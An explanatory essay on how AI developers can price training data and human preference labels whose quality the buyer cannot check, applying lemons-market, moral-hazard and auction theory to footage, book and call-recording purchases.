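# Paying for training data and human feedback whose quality cannot be checked before purchase

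## Hidden quality and the problem of inspecting data before buying it

Companies that develop AI models buy training data from many people and firms, and in most of these purchases the seller knows something about the data's quality that the buyer does not. Economists call this asymmetric information and have studied its effect on prices since the 1960s, usually using insurance, used cars and hired labour as examples. Training data adds a further difficulty, because a buyer who looks through the data to judge its worth has already received it. A contributor is a person or firm that supplies data or labels for payment, and a labeller is a contributor who produces labels to order, on material that the buyer provides.

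According to The Star's *YouTubers are selling their unused video footage to AI companies* (2025), OpenAI, Google and several other companies were paying hundreds of creators $1 to $4 a minute, and mostly $1 to $2, for footage that never went online. At the usual rate, a creator would earn $6,000 to $12,000 for a hundred hours of footage. Companies also sell their written records. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* describes SimpleClosure, a firm that winds down startups, which handled nearly 100 sales of company data in a year, at $10,000 to $100,000 per company.

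A labeller sells work that has not been done yet. Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) describes contractors for OpenAI who read a real user's ChatGPT prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of replies generated by the model. In the simplest form of this work, the labeller sees two replies and marks the better one, and this mark is called a preference label. Pay varies widely. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker in Britain who started at $15 an hour and in three months put in 36 paid hours and 12 unpaid hours of training, an average of $11.25 an hour. beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT on everything* reports that freelancers who write material about their own occupations for OpenAI get at least $50.

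### How data and labels train a model

Developers use existing text and video mainly as examples for a model to imitate. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text or reconstructs a degraded stretch of video, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's numerical parameters (its weights) to reduce the error. Developers can also use company records to build simulated workplaces where AI agents practise office tasks, according to Gizmodo.

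Developers use preference labels to teach a chatbot qualities that people can recognise more easily than they can state as a rule, such as tact or the absence of flattery. The labels are commonly used to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every reply a score r. Training fits these scores to the labels, with the probability that a labeller prefers reply A to reply B modelled as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores 2 points higher than B, the predicted chance that the labeller picks A is 88%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the labelled pairs.

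Careless labels distort those scores. If 30% of the labels are random clicks, the share of labels favouring A falls from 88% to about 77%, and the fitted gap between the scores shrinks from 2 points to about 1.2. A consistent bad habit does more damage than random clicking. If many labellers pick the longer reply without reading either, the chatbot learns to be long-winded.

### What quality means in each purchase

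The quality of existing data is how much it improves the buyer's model. *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan, 2026) uses a narrower definition that permits calculation. In its model, the buyer wants to estimate an unknown number, and each item of data equals that number plus a random error. Good data has errors with a small variance, σ². The average of n items has a variance of σ²/n, so a seller whose errors have four times the variance must deliver four times as many items for the same precision.

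The same footage can be good training data for one developer and poor for another. The creator knows how many of the clips are near-duplicates, and who else appears in them and might object. Only the developer knows whether it already holds ten thousand hours of similar footage. The pricing problem comes from the creator's private knowledge.

A preference label is good if the labeller read both replies with the buyer's instructions in mind and reported the judgement they really formed. It has no correct answer to match, as a label on a question of fact does. One of the OpenAI guides that Cox saw specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Two careful readers could easily disagree about which reply fits that better, so disagreement between labellers is poor evidence of carelessness.

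### Akerlof: one price for good and bad

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how hidden quality affects a market, with used cars as the example. People who buy a new car don't know whether it is good or a lemon (a bad car), but they have a fair idea after driving it for a while. Buyers of used cars can't tell the difference, so good cars and lemons must sell at the same price, which depends on the average quality of the cars on offer. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them. The average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too. Akerlof showed that this can continue until nobody trades, even if buyers value every car more than its owner does.

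Adverse selection occurs when the terms on offer attract a worse than average mix of sellers, because sellers know their quality and the buyer does not. The lemons problem is the spiral that can follow, in which a price based on average quality drives out good sellers and so lowers the average further.

Akerlof traced the problem to how a market divides the reward for quality. When buyers judge goods by a market-wide statistic, a seller who offers good merchandise raises that statistic for every seller and receives almost none of the benefit. A creator who sells 6,000 minutes of footage at a flat $1.50 per minute is in this position. Removing 1,000 shaky or repetitive minutes would improve the archive but cost the creator $1,500. Footage prices do vary, but The Star reports that 4K resolution, drone shots and 3D animation fetch more, and a buyer can check for these without watching the whole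 archive.

Three journals rejected Akerlof's article, two as trivial and one as wrong (CORE Econ, *Asymmetric information*). Akerlof later shared a Nobel prize for the work, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) judged the article probably the most important single contribution to its field.

Adverse selection drives good data out of a market only if its owners have something better to do with it. Their reservation prices, the lowest prices at which they are willing to supply, must rise with quality. The owner of a good car can go on driving it, but unpublished footage earns its creator nothing, and a startup that has closed has little further use for its old messages. The owners of excellent archives may therefore accept much the same price as the owners of poor ones. The buyer would then overpay for some archives and underpay for others without losing the good ones. Adverse selection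 returns when the better data has another outlet, for example when a creator could license the best shots to a broadcaster.

### Arrow: seeing the data is having it

Training data poses an inspection problem because buyers must see the data to value it, but once they have seen it, they may no longer need to pay for it. A car buyer, by contrast, can have a mechanic inspect a car without acquiring it. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described the same problem for research and inventions. A purchaser cannot know what a piece of information is worth before having it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". Economists call this Arrow's information paradox.

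Arrow wrote in the same passage that the paradox disappears if the seller keeps enforceable rights over the use of the information. He doubted that law could ever secure such rights completely, because any productive use of information reveals some of it and employees carry what they know from firm to firm. Contracts for footage give creators some of these rights. An agent told The Star that most of them forbid the AI company to make digital replicas of the creator or to mimic exact scenes. A creator can enforce such a clause when a recognisable copy turns up in public, but is much less likely to find out which training runs used the footage.

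Arrow suggested that a buyer who cannot inspect information before paying for it might judge it by the average value of that class of information in past experience. Akerlof's car buyers rely on the same kind of statistic. Inspection is the ordinary remedy for hidden quality, and without it uninformed buyers fall back on an average price, which is where adverse selection starts.

The paradox is weaker for a large archive than for an invention. Once an inventor explains an invention, the listener has all of it. A developer who watches ten minutes of a hundred-hour archive sees only one six-hundredth of the footage but learns a good deal about the rest, provided the archive is fairly uniform and the creator did not choose the ten minutes. Sampling works less well when a few rare items hold most of the value. It also requires sellers willing to give samples, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues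 found market conditions under which every seller prefers to show nothing.

Middlemen partly substitute for inspection. Akerlof observed that a merchant who can recognise quality and guarantee it may earn up to the full difference between what buyers would pay and what sellers would accept. Troveo and Calliope Networks, which gather footage from hundreds of creators and license it in bulk, play the merchant's role in this market. A firm that hopes to sell to the same few AI companies next year has much more reason to protect its reputation than a creator who sells stored footage once.

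### Quality fixed before the sale and effort chosen after it

Moral hazard arises when the seller chooses how much effort to make after the parties have agreed the terms, and the buyer cannot see that choice. Arrow described it for fire insurance, under the older name of the "moral factor". An insurer who looks at a burnt-out building has trouble telling bad luck from a decision by the owner, so a generous policy weakens the owner's reason to prevent fires. A buyer of labels has the same problem, because a strange label may come from a hard item or from a labeller who did not read the item.

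When the data already exists, adverse selection is the main problem. A higher price cannot improve footage shot last year; it can only change which archives are offered for sale. Moral hazard is a lesser problem, but it arises because a creator who knows that the buyer pays by the minute can film or generate filler and include it in the sale.

Moral hazard is the main problem in labelling. The labeller accepts an hourly wage or a price per task and decides afterwards how closely to read. CORE Econ gives a firm that cannot observe its home workers' effort as a standard example of hidden action, and this is a fair description of most labelling. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for having an AI do the training work. The buyer evidently detected some of this, but it is unclear from the number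 of dismissals how much went unnoticed. Some adverse selection also remains, because labellers have skills that predate their hiring, though how much remains is a separate question.

The two problems call for different remedies. Offering a higher price for existing data may attract better archives, but a higher flat wage does little to make labellers more careful unless the buyer can catch careless work and the labellers fear losing the job. The textbook remedies for hidden effort are closer monitoring and pay that depends on performance.

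### Posted prices, auctions and honest reports

Suppose that three creators have reservation prices of $0.80, $1.20 and $1.70 a minute. With a posted price, the buyer announces a fixed price and each contributor accepts or refuses it. At a posted price of $1.50, the first two creators sell and the third declines. In an auction, the contributors name their own prices, and a rule that everyone knows beforehand determines the winner and the payment. If the buyer takes the lowest bid and pays that amount, the first creator gains by bidding just below $1.20, but has to guess the second creator's reservation price to do so.

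The buyer can remove the guesswork by paying the lowest bidder the amount of the second-lowest bid. The first creator then gets $1.20 for any bid below that amount and loses the sale by bidding above it. This rule is incentive compatible, meaning that contributors do best by reporting honestly or making the effort the buyer wants. A labelling contract would be incentive compatible if careful reading paid the labeller more than random clicking, after accounting for the extra effort.

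Even when sellers report their costs honestly, the cheapest footage may be of poor quality. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues designed an auction that assesses cost and quality separately. Its payment rule makes sellers report their costs honestly, and the buyer estimates each seller's error variance from free samples. The buyer then multiplies that variance by the seller's cost, adjusted upwards for the extra payment needed to keep reports honest, and buys from the seller with the lowest product. A seller with variance 1 and an adjusted cost of $3 therefore beats one with variance 4 and an adjusted cost of $1.

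### Why a sale of training data is hard to undo

Guarantees, the first remedy Akerlof lists, move the risk of poor quality from the buyer to the seller. A money-back guarantee is simple for a car because the buyer has to give the car back, but a buyer who returns a data file can easily keep a copy, and the contributor has no reliable way to find out.

Training makes the transfer even harder to reverse. Each example slightly changes a very large number of weights, and its effects mix with those of all the other examples, leaving no separate record that an engineer could delete. The sure way to remove an example's influence is to retrain the model without it. Magis' *LLM Data Sales*, an essay by a startup founder, points out that a data owner can revoke a licence while the trained weights remain, that there is little precedent for forcing a licensee to destroy them, and that the cost of training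 makes such an order hard to obtain.

The essay contrasts this with ordinary data subscriptions. A bank that stops paying for Bloomberg's market data soon has only outdated prices, so the vendor can enforce its terms by threatening to cut off supply. A training set is valuable mostly for its volume and history. Once a developer has trained on it, the vendor has little left to withhold, and the prospect of future business gives both parties less reason to deal honestly.

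A money-back guarantee on data gives the buyer an incentive to claim that good data is bad, take the refund and keep a copy. Without a guarantee, the contributor can send poor data and keep the payment. A buyer of labels can likewise reject a good batch, refuse to pay for it and keep the labels.

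## Setting one price when contributors know the quality and the buyer does not

A developer that cannot inspect data before buying it or undo the purchase afterwards often has to set a price without knowing how good the data will be. AI companies that buy creators' unused footage are in roughly this position. The price they post affects the quality they get, because contributors with different data accept different prices.

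### How the market collapses

Suppose each contributor's data has a quality q, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The contributor knows q and will not sell for less than q dollars. The data is worth b × q dollars to the buyer, where b is greater than 1, so there is always some price at which both sides would gain from a sale. The buyer knows all of this except each contributor's q.

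If the buyer posts a price p (up to $1), contributors with quality up to p accept, and those with better data refuse. The data offered therefore has an average quality of p/2 and is worth b × p/2 to the buyer on average. The buyer profits on average only if b × p/2 is more than p, that is, if b is more than 2. This condition does not depend on p, so when b is below 2, the buyer loses money at every price.

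If b = 1.5 and the price is 60 cents, the data on sale has an average quality of 0.30 and is worth 45 cents to the buyer, who loses 15 cents on each purchase. If the buyer cuts the price to 45 cents to match, contributors whose data has quality between 0.45 and 0.60 withdraw, and the remaining data is worth only about 34 cents on average. Each further cut has the same effect, and the price falls towards zero. Data of quality 0.8 is never sold, even though it is worth $1.20 to the buyer and only 80 cents to its owner.

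With b = 3, the data on sale at 60 cents is worth 90 cents on average, so the buyer gains an average of 30 cents on each purchase. A higher price brings in more contributors and better data. At $1 every contributor sells, the average contribution is worth $1.50, and the buyer gains an average of 50 cents on each purchase. This is the buyer's best price, since anything above $1 costs more without attracting anyone new.

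Trade collapses completely at b = 1.5 because the worst data is worth nothing to anyone. Gerardi, Hörner and Maestri (2014), in *The Role of Commitment in Bilateral Trade*, discuss a variant in which the buyer also gets a fixed benefit from any item, regardless of quality. If that benefit is 10 cents and b is still 1.5, the average worth of the data on sale at price p is 0.75p plus 10 cents, and the buyer breaks even at 40 cents. The most profitable price is 20 cents, at which only the fifth of contributors with the worst data sell. The buyer could buy from everybody without losing money only if the fixed benefit were at least 25 cents.

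### A good contribution worth $10 and a worthless one

Suppose there are only two kinds of data, and the buyer cannot tell them apart. A good contribution is worth $10 to the buyer, and its owner will supply it for $6 or more. The owner of a worthless contribution will supply it for $1 or more.

At a price of $6, every contributor sells, and the buyer breaks even if 60% of them have good data. If 70% do, the average contribution is worth $7 and the buyer gains an average of $1 on each. If 50% do, the average is $5 and the buyer loses an average of $1 on each.

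At any price from $1 to just under $6, only the owners of worthless data sell. If a buyer who is unhappy with the quality at $6 cuts the price to $5, the owners of good data stop selling and the buyer pays $5 apiece for worthless data. Paying more than $6 raises the bill without improving the mix. The buyer's only sensible choices are therefore to pay $6 or buy nothing.

When the buyer buys nothing, large gains from trade can be lost. Suppose that five contributors out of ten have good data. Each good contribution is worth $10 to the buyer and its owner would accept $6, so trading all five would create a gain of $20. Supplying the five worthless contributions would cost $5, so trade with everyone would still leave the group $15 better off. But the buyer would have to pay $60 for data worth $50. The owners of worthless data would receive $25 more than the least they would accept, and the buyer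 cannot avoid paying it. Economists call this excess an information rent because sellers earn it by knowing something the buyer does not.

### The best offer an uninformed buyer can make

A buyer might hope to sort contributors by offering a choice of contracts. Suppose 70% of contributors have good data, and the buyer offers either a certain sale at $3.50 or a 50% chance of a sale at $6. The owner of good data would lose money at $3.50 and so picks the 50% chance. The owner of worthless data expects $2.50 after costs from either contract, so the buyer can make the certain sale more attractive to them by adding a cent to its price.

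The contracts reveal who has good data, but at too high a cost. The buyer makes $4 on half of the good contributions and pays $3.50 for every worthless one, for an average gain of 35 cents per contributor, compared with $1 from the plain $6 offer. The pair of contracts gives the same result as tossing a coin between posted prices of $6 and $1. The $1 price loses an average of 30 cents per contributor because only the 30% with worthless data accept it.

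This holds much more generally. Samuelson (1984), in *Bargaining under asymmetric information*, and Myerson (1985) worked out what any bargaining procedure can achieve when one seller knows the quality and one buyer does not. By their theorem, which Gerardi and colleagues restate, the chance of a sale cannot rise with quality in any procedure that the seller joins voluntarily and in which honesty is the seller's best choice. If better data were more likely to sell, on terms its owner would accept, sellers of worse data would claim to have it, since they give up less when they sell.

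Offering terms under which the chance of sale falls as quality rises is equivalent to choosing a posted price at random, as in the coin toss above. A random choice cannot earn the buyer more on average than the best of those prices. A buyer who can commit to the terms in advance therefore does best by offering a single take-it-or-leave-it price or staying out of the market.

The theorem is about the buyer's own profit. The procedure that maximizes the combined gain of buyer and seller may need an extra step, in which the worst goods always sell, middling goods sell with some probability and the best do not sell. Gerardi and colleagues find that the buyer earns nothing under this procedure. An AI company that sets its own prices therefore has little reason to choose it, though a public body that wanted as much data as possible to be used might.

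Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, show the accounting behind the theorem. For each level of quality, take the value to the buyer and subtract the seller's reservation price. Then subtract the extra money that the buyer must leave to everyone with worse data in order to reach this seller. The remainder is known as the virtual surplus. When reservation prices have a distribution function F with density f, the virtual surplus at reservation price s is

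value(s) − s − F(s)/f(s).

In the example with quality spread between 0 and 1, F(s)/f(s) equals s, so the virtual surplus is bs − 2s, or (b − 2)s. If b is below 2, this is negative at every quality above 0. Ausubel and colleagues conclude that no voluntary procedure, not just posted prices, can then produce trade.

The $10 and $6 example works the same way. Worthless data has a virtual surplus of −$1, because it costs $1 to provide and is worth nothing to the buyer. Good data brings a gain of $4, but the buyer must raise the price from $1 to $6 to get it, which also pays $5 more to each owner of worthless data. With 30 such owners for every 70 good contributors, the extra payments come to about $2.14 per good contributor and reduce the virtual surplus of good data to about $1.86. Weighted by the shares of 70% and 30%, the two virtual surpluses average $1, which is the profit from posting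 a price of $6.

### Keeping to the price

Samuelson's result assumes that the buyer makes one offer and stands by it. Suppose that half of the contributors have good data, so that a $6 offer would lose money. The buyer could first offer $1.50 to identify the owners of worthless data, then offer $6 to those who refuse. But an owner of worthless data who foresees the second offer will turn down 50 cents of profit now to collect $5 later. Everyone then refuses $1.50, so the first offer doesn't help the buyer identify who has worthless data.

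*Bargaining over a Divisible Good in the Market for Lemons* (Gerardi and Maestri, 2017) models a buyer who keeps making new offers. The model also has two levels of quality, though low-quality goods are worth something to the buyer. When the good must be traded whole, the buyer starts with low offers, which some owners of low-quality goods accept. Each refusal makes the buyer more confident that the good is high-quality, and after a delay the buyer offers a price that any owner would accept. Owners of low-quality goods are more willing to accept a low price early because they expect a long wait for the higher one, so the buyer keeps some profit.

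The buyer does worse if the good can be divided and each additional unit is worth less than the last. The buyer repeatedly offers a high price for a small part of the good and a low price for the remainder. All owners sell gradually at first, but owners of low-quality goods eventually sell the rest at once. As the offers become more frequent and the units smaller, the buyer's profit falls to zero. The buyer would gain by committing to refuse these small purchases, but cannot because each one looks worthwhile when the time comes.

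A video archive has both features, since a developer can license ten hours out of a hundred and each extra hour of similar footage usually adds less than the one before. Gerardi and Maestri assume that a buyer who owns part of the good learns nothing about the quality of the rest. But a developer can learn about the rest of an archive by watching the ten hours it has licensed, so the loss of profit in the model probably overstates the danger. The practical advice still seems sound, because contributors will hold out if a developer is known for raising its offer to those who do.

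The amount of trade that simple price offers preserve is harder to determine in general. In *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026) study a model in which the buyer and seller may value quality differently and the seller has some private signal of it. They compare the largest possible gains from trade with the gains in the worst equilibrium, which is the worst outcome where each side responds sensibly to the other. When the seller proposes the price, the buyer is uninformed and the distributions are reasonably regular, every equilibrium achieves at least π²/(4e) of the possible gains. Here e is about 2.718, and π is the probability that the seller receives the most pessimistic signal. A similar bound applies when the buyer proposes the price.

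This minimum is very low. If π is 30%, it is about 0.8% of the possible gains. Actual outcomes can be much better. In one of the paper's examples, with two equally likely levels of quality, an equilibrium achieves two thirds of the possible gains. But the gains can also be very small when π is small. In another example, the seller knows only whether quality falls below a threshold, and the buyer suspects that anybody willing to sell has had bad news, so sellers with good news cannot get an acceptable price. If one seller in ten has bad news, the gains in this equilibrium are under 1% of the maximum, because few sellers trade and those who do have poor goods. Contributors who know their quality exactly, as in the example with q between 0 and 1, almost never have the worst possible news, so the formula guarantees nothing.

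### Why an auction picks the worst data

Choosing the lowest of several bids, as companies often do when buying supplies, tends to select bad data when quality is hidden. Suppose again that 70% of contributors have good data and a reservation price of $6, and that the others have worthless data and a reservation price of $1. The buyer wants one contribution, invites five bids and pays the lowest bidder the second-lowest bid, so everybody bids their reservation price. The buyer then gets good data only if all five bidders have it, which has a probability of 0.7⁵, or 17%. A buyer who instead offers $6 to one contributor chosen at random gets good data 70% of the time.

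The buyer also loses an average of $1.96 per auction, compared with a gain of $1 from the random $6 offer. In 36% of auctions, exactly one bidder has worthless data, and the buyer pays that bidder $6 because the next-lowest bid is from a good contributor. In another 47%, at least two bidders have worthless data, and the buyer pays $1 for it. In the remaining 17%, every bidder has good data and the buyer makes $4. Inviting ten bidders instead of five would reduce the chance of getting good data to 3%.

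Buying in bulk doesn't help. If 500 contributors bid for 100 places, about 150 of them have worthless data, and bidders from this group fill all 100 places at $1 each. A buyer who instead chose 100 contributors at random and paid them $6 each would spend $600 and get data worth about $700.

The result also holds with more than two kinds of data, as in the earlier example where quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. With b = 3 and five bidders, the lowest quality averages one sixth and the second-lowest bid averages a third of a dollar, so the buyer pays an average of 33 cents for data worth 50 cents. The gain of 17 cents is a third of what the buyer earns on average by offering a posted price of $1 to a random contributor. With n bidders, the buyer earns (b − 2)/(n + 1) from the auction and (b − 2)/2 from the posted price. Whenever trade is possible in this example, the posted price does better,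 and each additional bidder widens the gap.

This reverses the usual effect of competition. When the seller's private information does not affect the good's value to the buyer, bargaining becomes more efficient as more traders join. In the market described by Ausubel and colleagues, which has equal numbers of buyers and sellers, the loss from private information shrinks with the square of the number of traders on each side.

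Manelli and Vincent (1995), in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, established when a buyer facing several sellers who know their own quality should hold an auction and when the buyer should approach sellers one at a time. Often the buyer should make a take-it-or-leave-it offer to each potential supplier in turn until one accepts. In their 1992 working paper, they noted that auctions typically deliver the lowest-quality object, and found them optimal in only a small class of settings.

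Whether the buyer should hold an auction or offer a fixed price depends on the virtual surplus, which is the data's value minus its cost, counting the extra payments to sellers of worse data as part of the cost. The virtual surplus rises with quality when value increases faster than this cost. If it rises throughout the range and sellers are alike except in their private information, the buyer should choose a seller at random and offer a fixed price that every seller would accept, or not buy at all if even this would lose money. If the virtual surplus falls throughout the range, the buyer should hold an ordinary auction with a maximum price.

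Public procurement provides some evidence that low bids bring poor quality. Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2023), in *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns*, describe research by Francesco Decarolis on Italian government contracts. Some contracts went to the lowest bidder. Others were awarded through average-bid auctions, which throw out extreme bids. Firms in these auctions bid so close together that the winner was nearly random. Delays and cost overruns tended to be lower in the average-bid auctions. This fits the theory, but a low price may also leave a competent winner too little money to do the work well, which would be a different problem.

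### Auctions that limit low bids

Some purchasing rules allow more price competition than a random choice but less than an ordinary auction. Lopomo and colleagues designed one, the lowball lottery auction. The buyer announces a floor price and a maximum price, and accepts no bids outside that range. The lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. Sellers who would have bid below the floor bid the floor instead, and if two or more of them do, the buyer draws the winner by lot and pays the floor price. Low-cost suppliers can still win, but they can't improve their chances by undercutting one another below the floor.

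Their worked example has two suppliers, each with a cost drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A supplier with cost c has a product worth 4c − 2c² to the buyer, so value rises steeply with cost at first, then levels off. With a price floor of 0.75, suppliers with costs of 0.2 and 0.5 both bid 0.75, and each has an even chance of selling at that price. If the costs are 0.5 and 0.9, the lower-cost supplier wins and is paid 0.9.

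The buyer's average gain with a floor price L is 1/3 + L³(1 − L)/3. A floor of 0 gives an ordinary auction and a floor of 1 gives a random choice at a fixed price, and the buyer gains about 0.33 from either. The best floor, 0.75, raises the gain to about 0.37, a little over 10% more, by using a lottery where quality varies most and competition where it varies less. Adding bidders also helps the buyer under the best floor, but it can hurt the buyer in an ordinary auction.

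The floor that is best for the buyer may not maximize the combined gain of the buyer and the suppliers. In the same example, the combined gain keeps rising as the floor goes up, and is greatest when the winner is chosen entirely at random. The buyer prefers a lower floor because price competition saves it money, but this saving is only a transfer from the suppliers.

Lopomo and colleagues proved that their auction is optimal if the virtual surplus first rises and then falls. *Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2026) extended the analysis to virtual surpluses that rise and fall any number of times. The best rule in this broader class is a bid-restricted auction, in which sellers may bid only within certain intervals. The gaps between intervals are placed where competition would harm quality most. Sellers compete normally within an interval, but those whose costs lie in a gap all bid the bottom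 of the next interval, and the buyer chooses among them at random.

Zhang gives an example with two sellers, in which the buyer's value is 1/(1.33 − q) and the cost q is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. Value rises slowly with q at first and then faster, so the virtual surplus falls and then rises. The best rule allows only bids from 0 to 0.346 or a bid of 1. It earns the buyer 0.448, compared with 0.413 from an ordinary auction and 0.394 from choosing a seller at random at a fixed price. A floor price does not help here because the harmful competition is among the more expensive sellers.

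The gap gives sellers a reason to underbid, which the payment rule has to remove. Suppose that both sellers have costs above 0.346 and one of them has a cost of 0.5. If this seller bids 1, it has an even chance of receiving 1, for an expected profit of 0.25. If it bids 0.346, it wins for certain and, under the usual second-price rule, still receives 1, for a profit of 0.5. Zhang's rule lowers that payment to 0.673, halfway between 0.346 and 1. Bidding 0.346 then earns only 0.173, so the seller does better to bid 1.

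| How the virtual surplus changes as the reservation price rises | Best rule for the buyer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Falls throughout | Ordinary auction with a maximum price | Manelli and Vincent |
| Rises throughout | Fixed price to a seller chosen at random | Manelli and Vincent |
| Rises, then falls | Auction with a floor and a maximum price | Lopomo and colleagues |
| Falls, then rises | Auction with a low range of bids and one permitted high bid | Zhang |

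These auctions beat a posted price only when paying more brings little improvement over some range of reservation prices. The running example has no such range. A floor of $3 would raise the price of worthless data from $1 to $3 without helping any good contributor win, and a floor of $6 is the same as the posted price. The lowball lottery might suit footage if the cheapest archives were mostly junk and price differences among the better ones reflected the creators' fame more than their videos' usefulness to a developer.

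To place a floor or a gap correctly, the buyer needs to know how reservation prices are distributed and how quality varies with them. The buyer needs less information to set a posted price, and can learn some of it from how contributors respond to different offers. All four rules also assume that the buyer discovers the quality too late to act on it. An auction can do better if the buyer tests the delivered data. In *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026), the buyer voids the contract if the data fails a statistical check.

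The formal results are also limited to a buyer who wants one item. When a developer would take every acceptable archive at the going rate, contributors do not compete for places, and the developer mainly has to choose a price level.

### When better data does not cost more

This reasoning, like Akerlof's, depends on better data having a higher reservation price. One reason to expect this is that contributors can sell the best data to other customers. Another is cost, since careful recording takes longer than careless recording, and fabricating data is usually cheaper than collecting it. But the assumption can be wrong, and the advice then changes a great deal.

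If reservation prices are unrelated to quality, the price no longer affects the mix of contributors, although the average contribution may still be poor. Suppose that good and worthless data in the running example both cost $1 to supply. At a price of $1 everybody sells, and if 70% of the data is good, the buyer gains an average of $6 per contribution. The buyer would break even if only 10% were good.

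The same change restores trade in the market that collapsed at b = 1.5. If reservation prices are still spread evenly from 0 to 1 but are unrelated to quality, contributions are worth 75 cents on average at any price. A buyer dealing with one contributor does best by offering 37.5 cents, which gains about 14 cents per offer on average. With several contributors, an auction works better, because the lowest bidder's data is now as good on average as anyone else's. A second-price auction with five bidders gives the buyer an average gain of 42 cents, compared with about 38 cents from offering the best single price to each of the five in turn.

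If better data is cheaper to supply, low prices improve quality. For example, a company with well-organized records may find them easier to export than a company with messy files. If the costs in the running example were reversed, so that good data cost $1 and worthless data cost $6, a buyer offering $1 would get only good data and gain $9 on each contribution. Offering $6 would also attract worthless data. In an auction with five bidders, good data would win unless all five had worthless data, which would happen about once in 400 auctions. Economists call this advantageous selection. Evidence is needed to determine whether it occurs among labellers or whether better labellers ask for more.

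Real groups of contributors are likely to be mixed. Suppose that 30 contributors out of 100 have worthless data and will sell at $1. Another 35 have good data with no other use, such as footage that a creator never intended to publish, and will also sell at $1. The last 35 have good data that a broadcaster might license, and want $6. Each good contribution is worth $10 to the buyer. At a price of $6, the buyer pays $600 for all 100 contributions, of which 70 are good, and gains $100. At $1, the buyer pays $65 for 65 contributions, of which 35 are good, and gains $285, even though the average quality is lower. Raising the price from $1 to $6 would bring in 35 more good contributions for an additional $535, or about $15 each, which is more than they are worth.

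## Choosing the level of the price and correcting for who accepts it

To choose between $1 and $6 in this example, the buyer has to know how many contributors would accept each price. A company new to a data market doesn't know this, so it has to start with a guess and learn from who accepts and who refuses.

### Flat offers for books and phone calls

In late 2024, the publisher HarperCollins asked authors to let an AI company train models on their books for three years, at a flat $5,000 per title. The author and the publisher would each get $2,500, according to Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024), which also reports that an anonymous source told Bloomberg the company was Microsoft. The request went to thousands of nonfiction authors, each of whom could accept or refuse (Authors Guild, *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*). The author of a 2017 children's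 book also received it, and BGR's *HarperCollins Asks Authors To License Their Books To Train AI Models* calls the sum non-negotiable. HarperCollins said the deal covered "select nonfiction backlist titles", so the publisher chose which older books to include. Beyond that selection, the reported terms include no test of how useful a book would be for training.

The economist Emily Oster, quoted by Gary Price (2025) in *Microsoft Offers Authors $5,000 to Train AI on Their Books*, thought the offer was aimed at authors who no longer collect royalties and would see it as free money. Authors with current bestsellers would presumably want more. This need not harm quality, because a book that has stopped selling may be as useful for training as one that sells well.

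The even split between author and publisher also affects which authors accept. An author who wants $4,000 will refuse $2,500, even though the developer would pay $5,000 for the book. The Authors Guild objects that the split gives the publisher far too much. A smaller share for the publisher would also let the developer get more books at the same price per title.

Neon, a phone app that was near the top of Apple's US download charts in 2025, paid users to record their calls and sold the recordings for AI training. Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* gives the price as 15 cents a minute, or 30 cents if the other person also used the app, up to $30 a day. According to heise online, Neon recorded only its own user's side of a call unless both people used the app, so the higher price paid for a complete conversation. The app could automatically check whether both people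 were users, but the advertised price did not depend on what they said. Users could withdraw as little as 10 cents, usually within three business days, according to iDrop News' *This App Records and Sells Your Calls*, so Neon had little time to find bad recordings before paying for them.

### Learning a price from acceptances and refusals

A buyer with a fixed budget gets less data if the price is so high that the money runs out early or so low that too few contributors accept. Suppose a buyer has $250 and can approach 1,000 contributors, whose reservation prices are spread evenly between $0 and $1. At 40 cents, 400 accept and $90 is left over. At 80 cents, the money runs out after about 312 purchases. The best single price is 50 cents, at which 500 contributors accept and the buyer spends the full $250.

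*Truthful Incentives in Crowdsourcing Tasks using Regret Minimization Mechanisms* (Singla and Krause, 2013) presents an algorithm that finds this price when the reservation prices are unknown. It offers each contributor in turn one price from a list, and its only feedback is whether the contributor accepts. For each price, the algorithm estimates the share of contributors who would accept by adding a margin for uncertainty to the share observed so far. The margin shrinks as the algorithm makes more offers at that price. The algorithm also calculates the share of contributors that the budget could pay for at each price. It then offers the next contributor the price for which the smaller of these two shares is largest.

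In the example, the possible prices are 25 cents, 50 cents and $1, and the budget could pay 100%, 50% or 25% of the contributors at those prices. The algorithm has no data at first, so it starts with an optimistic estimate that everyone will accept any price and offers 25 cents. About three quarters of contributors refuse. Once the optimistic estimate of the acceptance rate at 25 cents falls below 50%, the algorithm switches to 50 cents and mostly stays there. It never needs to try $1, because the budget could pay only a quarter of the contributors at that price. A refusal costs no money, but it uses up a contributor who might have accepted a higher offer.

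The algorithm guarantees that regret per dollar of budget falls to zero as the budget grows, where regret is the number of purchases the buyer loses by not posting the best single price from the start. Singla and Krause tested the algorithm in simulations and on data from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and report that it achieved 180% more than the best earlier method.

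The algorithm treats all contributions as equally valuable, which is a serious limitation when quality is hidden. If the 1,000 contributors had the earlier mix of 30% worthless data at $1 and 70% good data at $6, the algorithm would learn to spend a $300 budget on 300 worthless contributions. At $6, the buyer would get only 50 contributions, but about 35 of them would be good. An algorithm that learns only from acceptances is therefore suitable when quality is unrelated to the reservation price or when the buyer can check quality cheaply.

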